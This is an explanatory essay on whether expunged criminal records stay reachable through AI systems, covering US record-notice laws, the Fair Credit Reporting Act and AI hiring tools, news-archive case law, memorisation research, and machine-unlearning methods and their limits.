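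It is less clear whether the exemption still applies once a judge has expunged the arrest. Roe could argue that it doesn't, because the government no longer makes the record available. The broker could reply that the docket was public when it bought the data, and that it has no way to tell that anything has changed. A DROP request would not settle the matter, because it identifies a person and contains no information about court orders. A court's list identifies a case to delete but leaves the rest of the person's profile alone. A broker that received both could work out that the exemption had ended, but California's platform sends brokers consumers' requests and doesn't include sealing orders.

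### Whether AI developers hear about cleared cases

These systems do not routinely notify AI developers. Pennsylvania sends its list to companies that subscribe to its bulk data, Virginia sends its list to companies that register as record sellers, and California's requests go to registered brokers. The operator of the crawler that copied Roe's mugshot page in 2019 did not sign an agreement with a court to do so, and copying the page did not put the operator on any of these lists.

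Some developers might still fall under the laws' definitions. Virginia's covers any business engaged in "collecting, assembling, evaluating, or disseminating" the state's criminal records, apart from government bodies and news media. The phrase "engaged in the business of" most naturally describes a company whose product is records, so the definition would fit an AI tool that checks tenants' histories for landlords much better than a general chatbot. A lawyer could still argue that a developer collects such records if its web crawl includes thousands of Virginia arrest reports, and that its chatbot disseminates one when it describes an arrest. California defines a data broker as a business that gathers and sells information about consumers without getting it directly from them, which also fits a people-search site more easily than a company that sells access to a model. A developer that bought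 court records in bulk from Ohio and redistributed them would come under that state's rule like anyone else.

In Pennsylvania, a developer could also voluntarily apply for bulk data and agree to the same terms as a background-check company. It would then have to find the listed cases among billions of web pages. Many of those pages mention a name and a charge but no docket number, so the developer would have to match by name, with the same errors this causes in background checks.

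Virginia's confidentiality rules would also prevent a developer from using the notices for an output filter, which needs a permanent list to check answers against. A registered company may use the notices only to delete records, and must erase each notice afterwards. If the developer's next crawl picked up the same arrest from another site, the developer would have no notice left to match it against. California avoids this problem by requiring brokers to keep a list of deletion requests, but that means keeping some information about everyone who asked for deletion.

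Notices to record sellers can still protect people from AI search indirectly, when they lead a people-search site to take down a profile. This helps only where the profile was free to read, because a payment page already keeps out most crawlers and casual searchers. Ohio court officials say that criminal records themselves don't typically appear in ordinary search results, which more often lead to companies that charge for them.

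The copies an AI system can read most easily are therefore often free pages such as newspaper stories and mugshot galleries, and Virginia's register exempts the news media. Some newspapers, including Cleveland's Plain Dealer, now consider requests to change or remove a story after a court has sealed or expunged the case. Like the retired man's letter, such a request reaches only one publisher, and the person has to point out the arrest to someone who may have forgotten it.

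## US background-check law and whether it covers an AI's answer

A company can break federal law by selling an expunged record even if it never learned of the expungement. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, requires firms that sell reports on people to take care that the reports are accurate, and lets people see and correct what those firms hold. The act covers only certain reports from certain companies, so whether it covers an AI's answer about a person depends on who supplied the answer, who asked for it and why.

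### Consumer reports and the companies that make them

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency of information that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used, or collected to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as a tenancy.

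A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The definitions of agency and report are circular, because a report counts as a consumer report only if an agency made it, and a company is an agency only if it means to supply such reports. Disputes therefore often depend on how a company intended its customers to use its information.

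The Act's definition of a consumer report covers communication in any form, so a firm that has a language model write its reports is still subject to the Act. A firm can also be an agency without keeping a database. The Act covers agencies that merge other agencies' data on request and keep no copy, and calls them resellers. A person's "file" at an agency means everything it has recorded and retained about them, "regardless of how the information is stored". If the developer of a language model were an agency, Roe could argue that the model's weights were part of her file, although neither she nor the developer could easily read them.

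### Accuracy, age limits, notice and disputes

An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" whenever it prepares a report. This is a duty to take reasonable care, so an error in the report does not by itself prove a breach.

The Act also sets a seven-year limit on reporting arrests, and a later dismissal does not restart it. Police arrested Roe in March 2019, so since March 2026 an agency generally can't mention the arrest, whether or not a judge has expunged it. It can't mention that the prosecutor dropped the charge either, because that would reveal the arrest. The limit has exceptions, including one for jobs that pay $75,000 or more.

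In 1998, Congress removed the time limit on reporting convictions. If a court had not sealed the retired Ohio man's marijuana conviction, a regulated firm could lawfully have reported it for the rest of his life.

An employer that wants a background report must tell the applicant in a separate written document, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). It must also get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. The applicant can then dispute an entry. The reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete anything wrong or that it can't verify. It also needs procedures to stop a deleted entry from coming back, even when an outside supplier sends it again.

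Someone who sues over a careless breach can recover actual losses and legal fees. If the breach was wilful, a court can award up to $1,000 without proof of any loss, as well as punitive damages. These rights exist only if the document is a consumer report.

### The 2024 opinion on erased records

The accuracy rule does not mention expungement, but in January 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that interprets the Act, applied it to expunged records in an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024). The CFPB reasoned that once the law closes a record, a report that includes it is "misleading and inaccurate", because there is no longer any public record of the matter. It therefore rejected the argument that a firm's report of an expunged conviction is accurate.

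The test was whether the law would bar the report's user from getting the record directly from the government. A screening firm therefore needed procedures to keep such records out of its reports. The CFPB suggested collecting fresh data for each report, checking old data against updated sources, or asking courts for lists of expunged cases, like those Pennsylvania provides to subscribers.

This seems to conflict with the New Jersey Supreme Court's view that an expungement order does not change what happened. The two are compatible if a background check describes a person's current record. A landlord who reads "criminal record: shoplifting" would wrongly conclude that Roe has one. The CFPB's reasoning is less persuasive for a sentence such as "police arrested Jane Roe in March 2019", which remains true after an expungement. A prose report written by an AI model is more likely to contain such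 sentences than a printout of database entries.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, and still lists it on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It withdrew 67 documents that day, including an opinion against matching records to people by name alone. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the CFPB criticised none of the interpretations in its notice. The agency objected to issuing this sort of guidance at all. It said it might reissue some of the guidance but did not intend to prioritise enforcing it in the meantime.

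The Act itself did not change, so screening firms must still follow reasonable procedures, and people can still sue them. NCLC argues that the opinion's reasoning is as persuasive as before, and notes that courts still occasionally cite older commentary on the Act that regulators have withdrawn. NCLC advocates for consumers, but enforcement before the 2024 opinion supports its argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act, accused the screening firm HireRight Solutions in 2012 of failing to take reasonable steps to reflect expungements, and the CFPB made a similar accusation against General Information Services in 2015.

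The withdrawal probably matters more for the size of damages. The CFPB had warned that a firm breaches the Act wilfully if it acts against authoritative guidance. Without that guidance, a firm can more easily claim that it misread the law in good faith, and the people it harmed would then have to prove their losses. An appeals court is now considering whether reporting a sealed record can breach the accuracy rule, and its decision could settle much of this, at least for the states in its region.

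### TransUnion's eviction records

In October 2023 the two agencies sued TransUnion, one of the largest American credit reporting companies, and its subsidiary TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, which sells landlords reports on prospective tenants. The agencies alleged that the subsidiary knowingly or recklessly failed to follow reasonable procedures for eviction records.

Until April 2021, the subsidiary often listed several developments in one eviction case as separate evictions, gave the wrong outcomes and did not keep sealed eviction records out of its reports, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. For example, a tenant whose landlord filed a case, amended it and then dropped it could appear to have three evictions.

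The agencies also accused the company of not telling renters which outside vendors had supplied its criminal and eviction records, according to the CFPB's case page, *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. A renter who got TransUnion to correct an entry would not have known which vendor to contact next, and that vendor could have kept selling the same error to other screening firms.

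The companies agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million for consumers and a $4 million penalty, according to NCLC's *CFPB Also Fines TransUnion $8M for Deception About Delays in Security Freezes*. The court order, entered on October 18, 2023, required the subsidiary to take specific steps to make its reports accurate, including procedures to prevent it from reporting eviction filings without their outcomes. The settlement did not prove the allegations, and the order binds only the companies that agreed to it.

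Washington, D.C. seals an eviction case 30 days after it ends if the landlord loses. California closes many eviction cases to the public when the landlord files and opens them only if the landlord wins within 60 days, which leaves screening firms much less to copy. Lawmakers could hardly do the same with arrests, because the public has a strong interest in knowing whom the police are holding.

### A screening report, an employer's question and a neighbour's question

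Suppose an employer buys a report on Jane Roe from a screening company, which has a language model search the web and write it. This is a consumer report because the company regularly gathers information on applicants and sells it to employers for hiring. Roe is entitled to notice, a copy and a chance to dispute its contents.

If the model finds the 2019 newspaper story and includes the arrest, the company can't blame an outdated court file. It might still argue that the CFPB's reasoning applies only to public records and that a newspaper story isn't one. Roe has a firmer argument under the seven-year limit, which applies to old arrests and almost any other old adverse item, wherever the agency found it.

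Suppose the employer asks a general chatbot whether Roe has ever been in trouble with the police. The answer bears on her character, and the employer uses it for hiring, but the chatbot's developer is probably not a consumer reporting agency. The developer may charge a subscription, and its systems gather information about people, but it sells a general assistant and does not collect that information to supply hiring reports, even if one customer uses an answer that way.

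The closest precedent is *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015), from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. LinkedIn offered employers a tool that found members who had worked at the same companies as an applicant. A woman lost a job offer after an employer contacted people it had found this way, and she sued, arguing that the search results were consumer reports. The court dismissed the suit, reasoning that members had given LinkedIn the information themselves, that LinkedIn gathered it to help them share it, and that the results helped an employer find references but did not describe the applicant's character.

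Much of that reasoning does not fit a chatbot that repeats an old arrest. Roe never told the developer about her arrest, and the answer does describe her conduct. The developer would have to rely mainly on the argument that it built a general product. That argument would be weaker if the developer advertised the chatbot for checking applicants or sold recruiters a special version.

If the developer is not a consumer reporting agency, the employer owes Roe none of the notices that go with a consumer report, and she may never find out that anyone asked about her. Some states forbid employers to consider an erased record no matter how they learned of it, but she would have to find out why she lost the job before she could use such a law. Asking the chatbot also saves the employer money and paperwork.

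The Act is even less likely to apply when a neighbour asks the chatbot about Roe out of curiosity, since nobody is deciding whether she gets a job, a loan or a home. Yet the same neighbour could not lawfully buy her report from a screening company. The definition also covers information that an agency collected for such decisions, and the Act lets agencies supply it only for listed purposes, which do not include curiosity. The Act requires the screening company to try to get her record right and to turn the neighbour away, but it places neither obligation on the chatbot's developer.

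### The suit against Eightfold

Some software companies build hiring products that fall between a screening company's service and a general chatbot, and they do not call these products background checks. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants filed a class action in a California state court against one such company, Eightfold AI. Its customers include Microsoft and PayPal, according to Fortune (2026).

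The applicants allege that Eightfold compiles information such as social media profiles, location data and online activity, and that it assesses and labels people, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human reads their applications. The complaint also accuses Eightfold of doing this without consent, the required disclosures or any way to report mistakes, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026). The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and two California laws. Eightfold disputes the claims.

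The case has since moved to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act does not apply to a tool that analyses what applicants have provided.

Whether the Act applies depends heavily on where the data comes from. It excludes reports that contain only information about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report, and the National Law Review expects that the court may have to consider this exemption. An employer that ranks its own applicants from their CVs looks much like an exempt case. But the exemption applies only if all the information is first-hand, and the technology publication Built In reports that the company says its data comes partly from career sites, job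 boards and LinkedIn.

The court may also have to decide whether Eightfold or the employer evaluates the applicants. A company that makes spreadsheets does not become a consumer reporting agency when an employer uses one to rank applicants, but a firm that investigates applicants and sends back scores does. Eightfold says it supplies a tool that employers use, while the applicants say it investigates and scores them.

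In November 2024 the CFPB issued a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, in which it took the position that these products could be consumer reports. It later withdrew the circular and its opinion on erased records on the same day, so the applicants can use the circular's reasoning but can't cite it as current policy.

TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts should leave the matter to legislators and not stretch a decades-old statute to cover AI developers. The statute's age is a weak objection, because Congress defined agencies by what they do with information, not by the machines they use. The risk of stretching the statute is more serious, because a ruling that treats the developer of any applicant-scoring software as an agency could cover ordinary office tools.

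The suit over this question was still pending on October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). It is not about criminal records, but the ruling could affect people who have them. If Eightfold wins on the ground that employers run the software themselves, another company could sell employers a tool that searches the web for applicants' old arrests and argue that it doesn't owe applicants accuracy or a way to dispute the results. If the applicants win, companies that make hiring tools would have those duties. Developers of general chatbots probably would not, because the ruling would concern a product made for hiring.

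### Old news stories and *Martin v. Hearst*

The Act limits what a screening company may do with a newspaper story but does not require the newspaper to remove the story. Section 230, a federal law, gives online services broad immunity for what other people publish through them. Someone with an erased record therefore has to challenge the publisher, as a woman in Connecticut did in *Martin v. Hearst*.

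In 2010 police arrested a woman and her two sons on drug charges at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and local media reported it. About a year later the state dropped the charges against her. The state's erasure law then automatically closed the record and "deemed" her never to have been arrested. The publishers refused to take the stories down, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, and she sued them for libel and invasion of privacy.

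She accepted that the stories were true when they appeared (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Statute allowing 'erasure' of arrest records doesn't require newspapers to erase news*, 2015). But like the former aide in the New Jersey case, she argued that the law had since made them false.

The trial judge disagreed, finding that the statute "does not purport to change history". The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in January 2015, ruling that the erasure law creates a legal fiction that protects a person in dealings with courts and the government but does not make an accurate news report unlawful.

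She also argued that the stories misled readers because they did not mention that the state had dropped the charges. The court rejected this too, reasoning that readers know some people who are arrested are innocent and prosecutors drop some cases. In 2024 the CFPB took the opposite view of background checks, saying it is misleading to report an arrest without its dismissal. The difference is reasonable, because a news story describes events up to the day it appeared, while a landlord expects a background check to be current. But if an AI system reads the 2010 story and tells a landlord that the woman "has a drug arrest", it leaves out the date that made the omission excusable.

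The appeals court based its decision on the wording of Connecticut's statute and did not discuss the First Amendment. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks it would have led to the same result. In *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet* (2015), he wrote that a law extending erasure to independent publishers "would unquestionably violate the First Amendment". His main concern was that the public would lose the ability to monitor the government. Arrests that end in dropped charges can show that police acted without good reason. If stories about them became libellous once the charges were dropped, newspapers would have to delete their evidence of wrongful arrests. They would also have to track every case they had reported, and no court would notify them of the outcome.

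The woman's lawyer, quoted by Courthouse News, called the online story "essentially a scarlet letter" and said she had become unemployable despite having no criminal record. The appeals court acknowledged that an employer or landlord could easily find an arrest through Google. The privacy argument is that Connecticut promised her a fresh start but delivered it only in official files, which are harder for employers to search than the web. A publisher could protect her without deleting the archive by adding the outcome of her case to the story or keeping the story out of searches for her name.

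American law does not protect every true statement about an arrest. The Fair Credit Reporting Act forbids consumer reporting agencies to report most arrests after seven years, even if the record is accurate. The law's defenders can argue that a screening report is a private commercial product that one customer buys to make a decision about one person, while a newspaper publishes to everyone. A chatbot's answer resembles both. It goes to one customer and may concern one private person, but the developer is not in the business of vetting people, and the chatbot may also be asked about a public figure, such as a senator who was arrested.

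Congress could avoid much of the free-speech problem by regulating how employers and landlords use AI answers about people's records. It could, for example, require employers to show applicants any AI answer that led to a rejection and give them time to reply. This would not restrict newspapers or chatbots. However, employers could ignore the rule with little risk of being caught, and it would not stop a neighbour from asking a chatbot about someone's record.

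## Finding and removing a person's record inside a language model

If a web crawl puts an expunged record into a language model's training data, the model's ability to repeat the record depends mostly on how often it appeared in that data. It is hard to find out what a model has retained about one person, and harder to remove it without harming the rest of the model.

### How erased records get into training data

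Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied public web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them. Its October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages. According to Press Gazette, The New York Times said when it sued OpenAI in 2023 that Common Crawl made up 60 percent of the training mix for the model GPT-3.

A website's owner can keep Common Crawl's crawler away with a short file of instructions, but removing a page it has already copied is harder. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, explained that staff cannot edit a published archive file without breaking its integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, staff leave its pages out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools.

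Skrenta was answering an investigation by The Atlantic, which accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers. The magazine found articles from the Times and from Danish publishers still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. No content file appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land. Skrenta denies misleading anyone, and told the reporter that the file format is permanent and "you can't delete anything from it." Both accounts imply that if Jane Roe's local newspaper asked Common Crawl to remove the story about her arrest, a search of the public index would find nothing, but anyone who had downloaded the 2019 files would still have the story.

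Collections of court documents are another source of personal records in training data. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of about 256 gigabytes of legal text from 35 sources, gathered for training models. It keeps the names that courts publish, including those of American criminal defendants. One reason is that masking names automatically would make legal text harder to understand, since a sentence about what a judge wrote in *Brown* means little without the name of the case.

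To have a document removed from the Pile of Law, a person first asks the original source to take it down and then tells the dataset's maintainers, who update their copy. This suits an expunged case better than Common Crawl's approach, because a court that closes a case may take down its own documents, and the maintainers then update the dataset to match. But the person has to know that the dataset exists and that it contains the case. Updating the dataset also doesn't change copies that developers have already downloaded.

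A dataset that follows each source's rules can still mix records that countries treat very differently. Henderson and colleagues note that American federal courts almost never remove criminal cases from public view, while Germany automatically seals nearly all criminal records after a set time. German courts have fined people for publicising a criminal history after expungement. A model trained on American documents can still answer questions from people in Germany.

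Developers could filter out such records themselves. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues reviewed five major training-data projects and found that none explicitly filtered potentially sensitive personal information. All five removed duplicate text, which unintentionally gives some protection against memorisation.

### How repetition affects what a model retains

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition by adding texts to the training data of their own models. The texts included biographies of invented people and the opening sentences of real European Court of Human Rights judgments, which describe the person bringing the case. The researchers randomly chose how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times, then tested whether the trained models could supply missing personal details.

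With 16 copies, a model with 8 billion weights got the details right almost every time when the question already contained much of the biography, but its accuracy fell sharply when the question gave only a name. The researchers could test name-only questions only on the invented people. A former neighbour who already knows where Jane Roe lived and worked would get more accurate answers from a chatbot than a landlord who types only her name.

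Larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions, but a given number of copies had less effect when there was more training text. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter left more than texts spread throughout. Commercial models are usually larger than these, which would lower the number of copies needed, but they also train on far more text, which would raise it, so the 16-copy result can't serve as a threshold for Roe.

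Removing duplicates may help less than it seems. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the invented biographies. After many repetitions, the larger model trained this way did better than the model trained on exact copies at answering questions that contained only a name. If several websites reword the same police report, software that deletes identical passages will miss the reworded versions, and the variety may make the facts easier for a model to recall.

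A story that appeared only once in the training data is hard even to detect. The researchers ran standard tests for whether a model had trained on a biography. The best test scored 0.57 for biographies that had appeared once and 1.0 for those that had appeared 64 times, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If only Roe's local paper covered her arrest, an outsider probably couldn't establish that the model had trained on the story.

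### WikiMem: measuring what a model links to a name

In *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), Dimitri Staufer, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, developed a test for individual facts about individual people. He took 243 properties of people, including occupation, blood type and "convicted of", from Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia. For each property he prepared sentences with blanks for a name and a fact, more than 5,000 in all, and he called the collection WikiMem.

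WikiMem measures the probability a model assigns to a complete sentence, rather than relying on a chatbot's answers. It uses negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The model assigns each word (strictly, each word fragment) a probability given the words before it. The NLL is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities with the sign reversed, so a lower NLL means the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

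A low NLL alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything about a person. Some facts are common, and some names suggest a nationality or a sex. Staufer therefore compares the sentence with one about "this person", and then with sentences that use slightly altered versions of the name:

score = [NLL(this person) − NLL(name)] − α × average of [NLL(this person) − NLL(similar name)]

The first bracket measures how much the real name helps. The second part measures how much similar-looking names help, and α, which Staufer set to 1, determines how heavily to count it.

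Suppose a court expunged the forgery conviction of a fictional man, Mark Ellery. The sentence "This person was convicted of forgery" has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 9. Replacing "This person" with his name lowers the NLL by 4, to 5. Misspelled names such as "Mark Ellrey" lower it by an average of 1.5, so the score is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Because NLL is logarithmic, the sentence is about twelve times (e to the power 2.5) as likely with his name as with similar names.

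Staufer then scores up to 100 wrong answers in the same way, such as fraud and arson, and counts a fact as memorised if the true answer ranks first. If fraud scored 2.8 for Ellery, the test would not count his forgery conviction as memorised, even though his name made it more likely. Memorisation strength is the number of standard deviations between the true answer's lead over its closest rival and the average of the other candidates' leads, which are mostly negative. If forgery leads by 1.0, and the other leads average −2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its strength is (1.0 + 2.5) / 1 = 3.5.

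The experiment covered 15 models and 200 people, half with a strong presence on Wikipedia and half with a weak one. Staufer tested only the five most common properties: occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship. The experiment therefore did not measure whether models had memorized criminal convictions.

The table gives results for three models. The memorisation rate is a strict measure because it depends on the model ranking the true answer first across many wordings of the same fact.

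| Model | Rate, well-known people | Rate, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with nothing memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

People with a stronger web presence had higher memorisation rates in every model. Very small models memorised little, but among larger models the rate did not always increase with size. Mistral-Small has more than three times as many weights as Mistral-7B but memorised less, which Staufer suspects is because its developer filtered the training data or removed duplicates. Memorisation strength did keep rising with size, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in one with 70 billion weights.

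Estimates of memorisation depend on the measure as well as the model. If a fact counts as memorised when any wording of the prompt retrieves it, LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised more than 80 percent of the facts about well-known people. Someone checking whether a model still holds a conviction might prefer this looser count, because a user needs only one wording that works.

In Staufer's tests, adding other true facts about a person lowered the scores, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. Staufer thinks the extra facts made more continuations plausible. Another likely reason is that Wei and colleagues' prompts repeated the training text word for word, while Staufer's combined facts from a database.

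Even the "lesser-known" people had entries in Wikidata, so most would be far more prominent online than someone who once appeared in four sentences of a police log. The trend suggests that models retain much less about someone like that. Private people whose arrests drew wide coverage may be an exception, since that coverage alone may mention their names hundreds of times.

### Audits of private individuals

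In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), Staufer and the psychologist Kirsten Morehouse adapted the test into a tool that ordinary people could try on themselves. They had 303 residents of the European Union enter their names and choose three of 50 features. The tool tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and participants marked the model's answers as right or wrong.

The model's top answer was right 45 percent of the time. For 11 features it was right at least 60 percent of the time, including sex (94 percent), native language (77 percent) and hair colour (72 percent). It did badly on details that are hard to guess, with 2 of 44 dates of birth and none of 47 heights correct. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the tool sent it the first two characters of the true answer, along with 20 random pairs.

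Only three participants tested "convictions", and GPT-4o was right for one. One person tested "place of detention", and the model was wrong. These samples are too small to show whether GPT-4o retains criminal records. The results for "number of people killed" better illustrate the difficulty of finding a person's record in a model. GPT-4o was right for seven of eight people, but the answer was presumably zero, which is right for almost everyone.

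Participants in a separate survey worried especially about phone numbers and medical conditions, but fewer than 3 percent of the volunteers who used the tool chose to ask about either. Someone with an expunged conviction has even less reason to type it into a researcher's website. Future studies could recruit such people through legal aid clinics, though the clinics might reasonably hesitate to send clients' names to an AI company.

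*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a correct answer doesn't show that the model memorised a record. The model might have inferred the fact from clues, combined several indirect sources or guessed what is usual. More unusual details are better evidence of memorisation. For example, a model has less than one chance in 35,000 of guessing a famous person's full date of birth. A model could guess a common charge such as shoplifting, but if it also produced the month, the town and the shop, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

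A model's guesses can also follow stereotypes. Participants who thought their names revealed their national or cultural background reported correct answers 50 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Staufer and Morehouse warn that such associations could be especially harmful for criminal convictions, where they may reflect racial bias. Deleting documents would not fix these guesses or other invented accusations.

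The audits still give some evidence that models retain facts about ordinary people. Answers were right 61 percent of the time for information that participants had seen or put online, and 32 percent of the time for the rest. But people may put easily guessed facts online more often, which could also explain the gap. An AI system is still more likely to find an old arrest of someone like Roe through a live web search than in the model's weights.

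### Retraining without the record

The surest way to remove a record from the weights is to delete every copy from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning. The developer must still have the data and find every copy, including reworded ones.

Retraining a model without a person's record takes a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues needed about 7,620 hours of processor time on specialised chips, or five days on 64 chips, to train a model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many. At the same rate, retraining an 8-billion-weight model on that much text would take more than a million chip-hours each time a developer granted a removal request.

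Developers could collect removal requests and leave those records out of the next model. This costs little extra if they are training one anyway, but people have to wait, and the old model may stay in use. Developers also have to keep a list of what to leave out, because the archived crawl files will still contain the records.

Developers can reduce the computation needed to remove a document by splitting the training data into parts in advance. They train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. To remove a document, they retrain only the model whose part contained it. With 100 equal parts, one deletion takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining.

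Training a separate model on each of 100 parts of the text saves much less retraining as removal requests accumulate. If 100 requests each concern one document, and the documents are spread at random among the parts, about 63 of the models need retraining (100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)). Removing one arrest that five websites reported could require retraining five models. Each model also learns from only a hundredth of the text, which usually makes it worse, so the approach suits large language models poorly.

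Some researchers instead keep facts out of the weights as far as possible. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined a model that looks up facts in a separate database, whose public version contains 54.6 million entries. An administrator removes a fact by deleting its entry. The audit concluded that what such a system forgets depends mainly on whoever runs the database. An administrator who deleted the entry for Roe's arrest but missed one about her court date would leave part of her record behind. The tested model was small, with 382 million weights, and it is unclear how well the design would work in a leading chatbot.

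### Changing the model that already exists

Because retraining costs so much, most research concerns approximate unlearning, in which developers adjust the trained model just enough to suppress certain information. They need a forget set of text to remove and usually a retain set of text whose effects they want to preserve. For Roe, the forget set might contain the newspaper story and several questions and answers about her arrest. The retain set might contain other local news and general text.

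Training normally lowers the NLL of the text that a model sees. A simple unlearning method does the reverse for the forget set, while continuing normal training on the retain set. It does this by minimising the following loss, where λ sets how strongly to protect other knowledge:

loss = λ × (average NLL on the retain set) − (average NLL on the forget set)

Suppose λ is 1 and the average NLL starts at 3 on the retain set and 2 on the forget set, so the loss is 3 − 2 = 1. Training then raises the forget set's NLL to 9, so the model is very unlikely to produce the sentences about Roe. If the retain set's NLL has risen only to 3.1, the loss is 3.1 − 9 = −5.9, and the developer has done well.

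But the forget term has no floor, so continued training can wreck the model. If the NLLs rose to 12 and 40, the loss would fall further, to −28, though the model would by then be nearly useless. Developers can stop early or use a formula whose forget term levels off as the unwanted text becomes unlikely, such as negative preference optimisation. *GONE* (2026) compares a newer technique with both that method and the simple one.

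Other methods reward a model for answers that omit the unwanted facts, or alter its internal signals when those facts come up. All of them are difficult because the model does not store Roe's arrest in one place. The numbers that help it complete the sentence about her also help it write about other arrests, other people called Jane and the town where she lived.

### Tests on facts about real people

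The most common test on real people is the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, known as RWKU. Developers try to remove what a model has learned about a celebrity, then ask it "forget" questions about the celebrity and "neighbour" questions about related facts it should keep, such as facts about the celebrity's works. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes a version with 100 famous people, 13,131 forget questions and 11,379 neighbour questions. More than half of the forget questions are written to get around the removal.

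RWKU scores answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct text they contain. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) used it to test reward-based unlearning on a model with 3 billion weights. For one reward, tested on ten people, the median score on facts the model was supposed to lose (the forget score) fell by 0.316. The median score on facts it was supposed to keep (the neighbour score) fell by 0.073, about a quarter as much. Results varied a lot between people. The fall in the forget score ranged from 0.173 to 0.376 for the middle half of them, and in some runs the score hardly changed.

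Models with good forget scores can also behave very differently. All four rewards in the study lowered the forget score, but one resulting model gave broad answers that leaked little, while another refused almost every question. Refusing could be acceptable for Roe if the model refused only questions about her arrest. But if a chatbot answers questions about everyone except Roe, a landlord may conclude that she has something to hide.

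*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports more complete removal with a method that targets the model's internal signals for a person. The researchers tested it on 11 public figures in LLaMA 3.1-8B. The main measure of remaining knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0 for the singer Ariana Grande and from 0.67 to 0 for Barack Obama. Removing a second group afterwards did not restore knowledge of the first, which matters because real requests would arrive one after another. But 0.83 and 0.67 look like five out of six and four out of six, so each score may be based on only a few questions.

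Wei and colleagues set a harder test, though with invented people. They tried to remove half of the biographies that a model had seen 256 times while preserving the other half. Their target was the behavior of a model trained without any of these texts. None of the three unlearning methods reached that target without damage, as each also weakened the model's memory of the biographies it should have kept. The result suggests that removing one defendant's record could damage a model's knowledge of other defendants in similar documents, including those whose records the public has good reason to know about.

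None of these tests measures what would happen to a private person's record. Researchers lack a real dataset, largely because privacy laws prevent them from using or releasing private data, according to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). Celebrities are convenient to test on instead, but facts about them appear thousands of times in training data. Roe's record would probably leave a much weaker trace in the model, which might make it easier to suppress but would also make it harder to tell whether the method had any effect.

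### Whether removed facts stay removed

Researchers have often recovered facts that an unlearning method had apparently removed. Staufer describes this as a common weakness of existing methods, which usually lack mathematical guarantees. Approximate unlearning makes a model less likely to state a fact, but the fact may still affect the weights in ways that ordinary questions do not reveal.

Imperfect unlearning could still protect Roe from a landlord who asks a chatbot two questions about an applicant, because the landlord is unlikely to try to recover the unlearned information. It offers less protection against a skilled person looking for information about someone in particular, especially if the developer has published the model's weights. Publishing the weights also lets people keep using the version from before the unlearning.

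Roe would have trouble checking that the developer had done what it promised. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the developer, who can compare the model before and after the change, from an outsider, who can only query the deployed version and look for signs that it treats the removed information differently from other text. Any such signs could themselves reveal that the developer had removed something.

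### A removal request repeats the record

Unlearning methods require a description of what to remove. A person can ask a search engine to remove a page by submitting its address, but a model's weights contain no such addresses. To remove Roe's record, someone has to write down that police arrested her for shoplifting, and then perhaps reword it twenty ways for the forget set.

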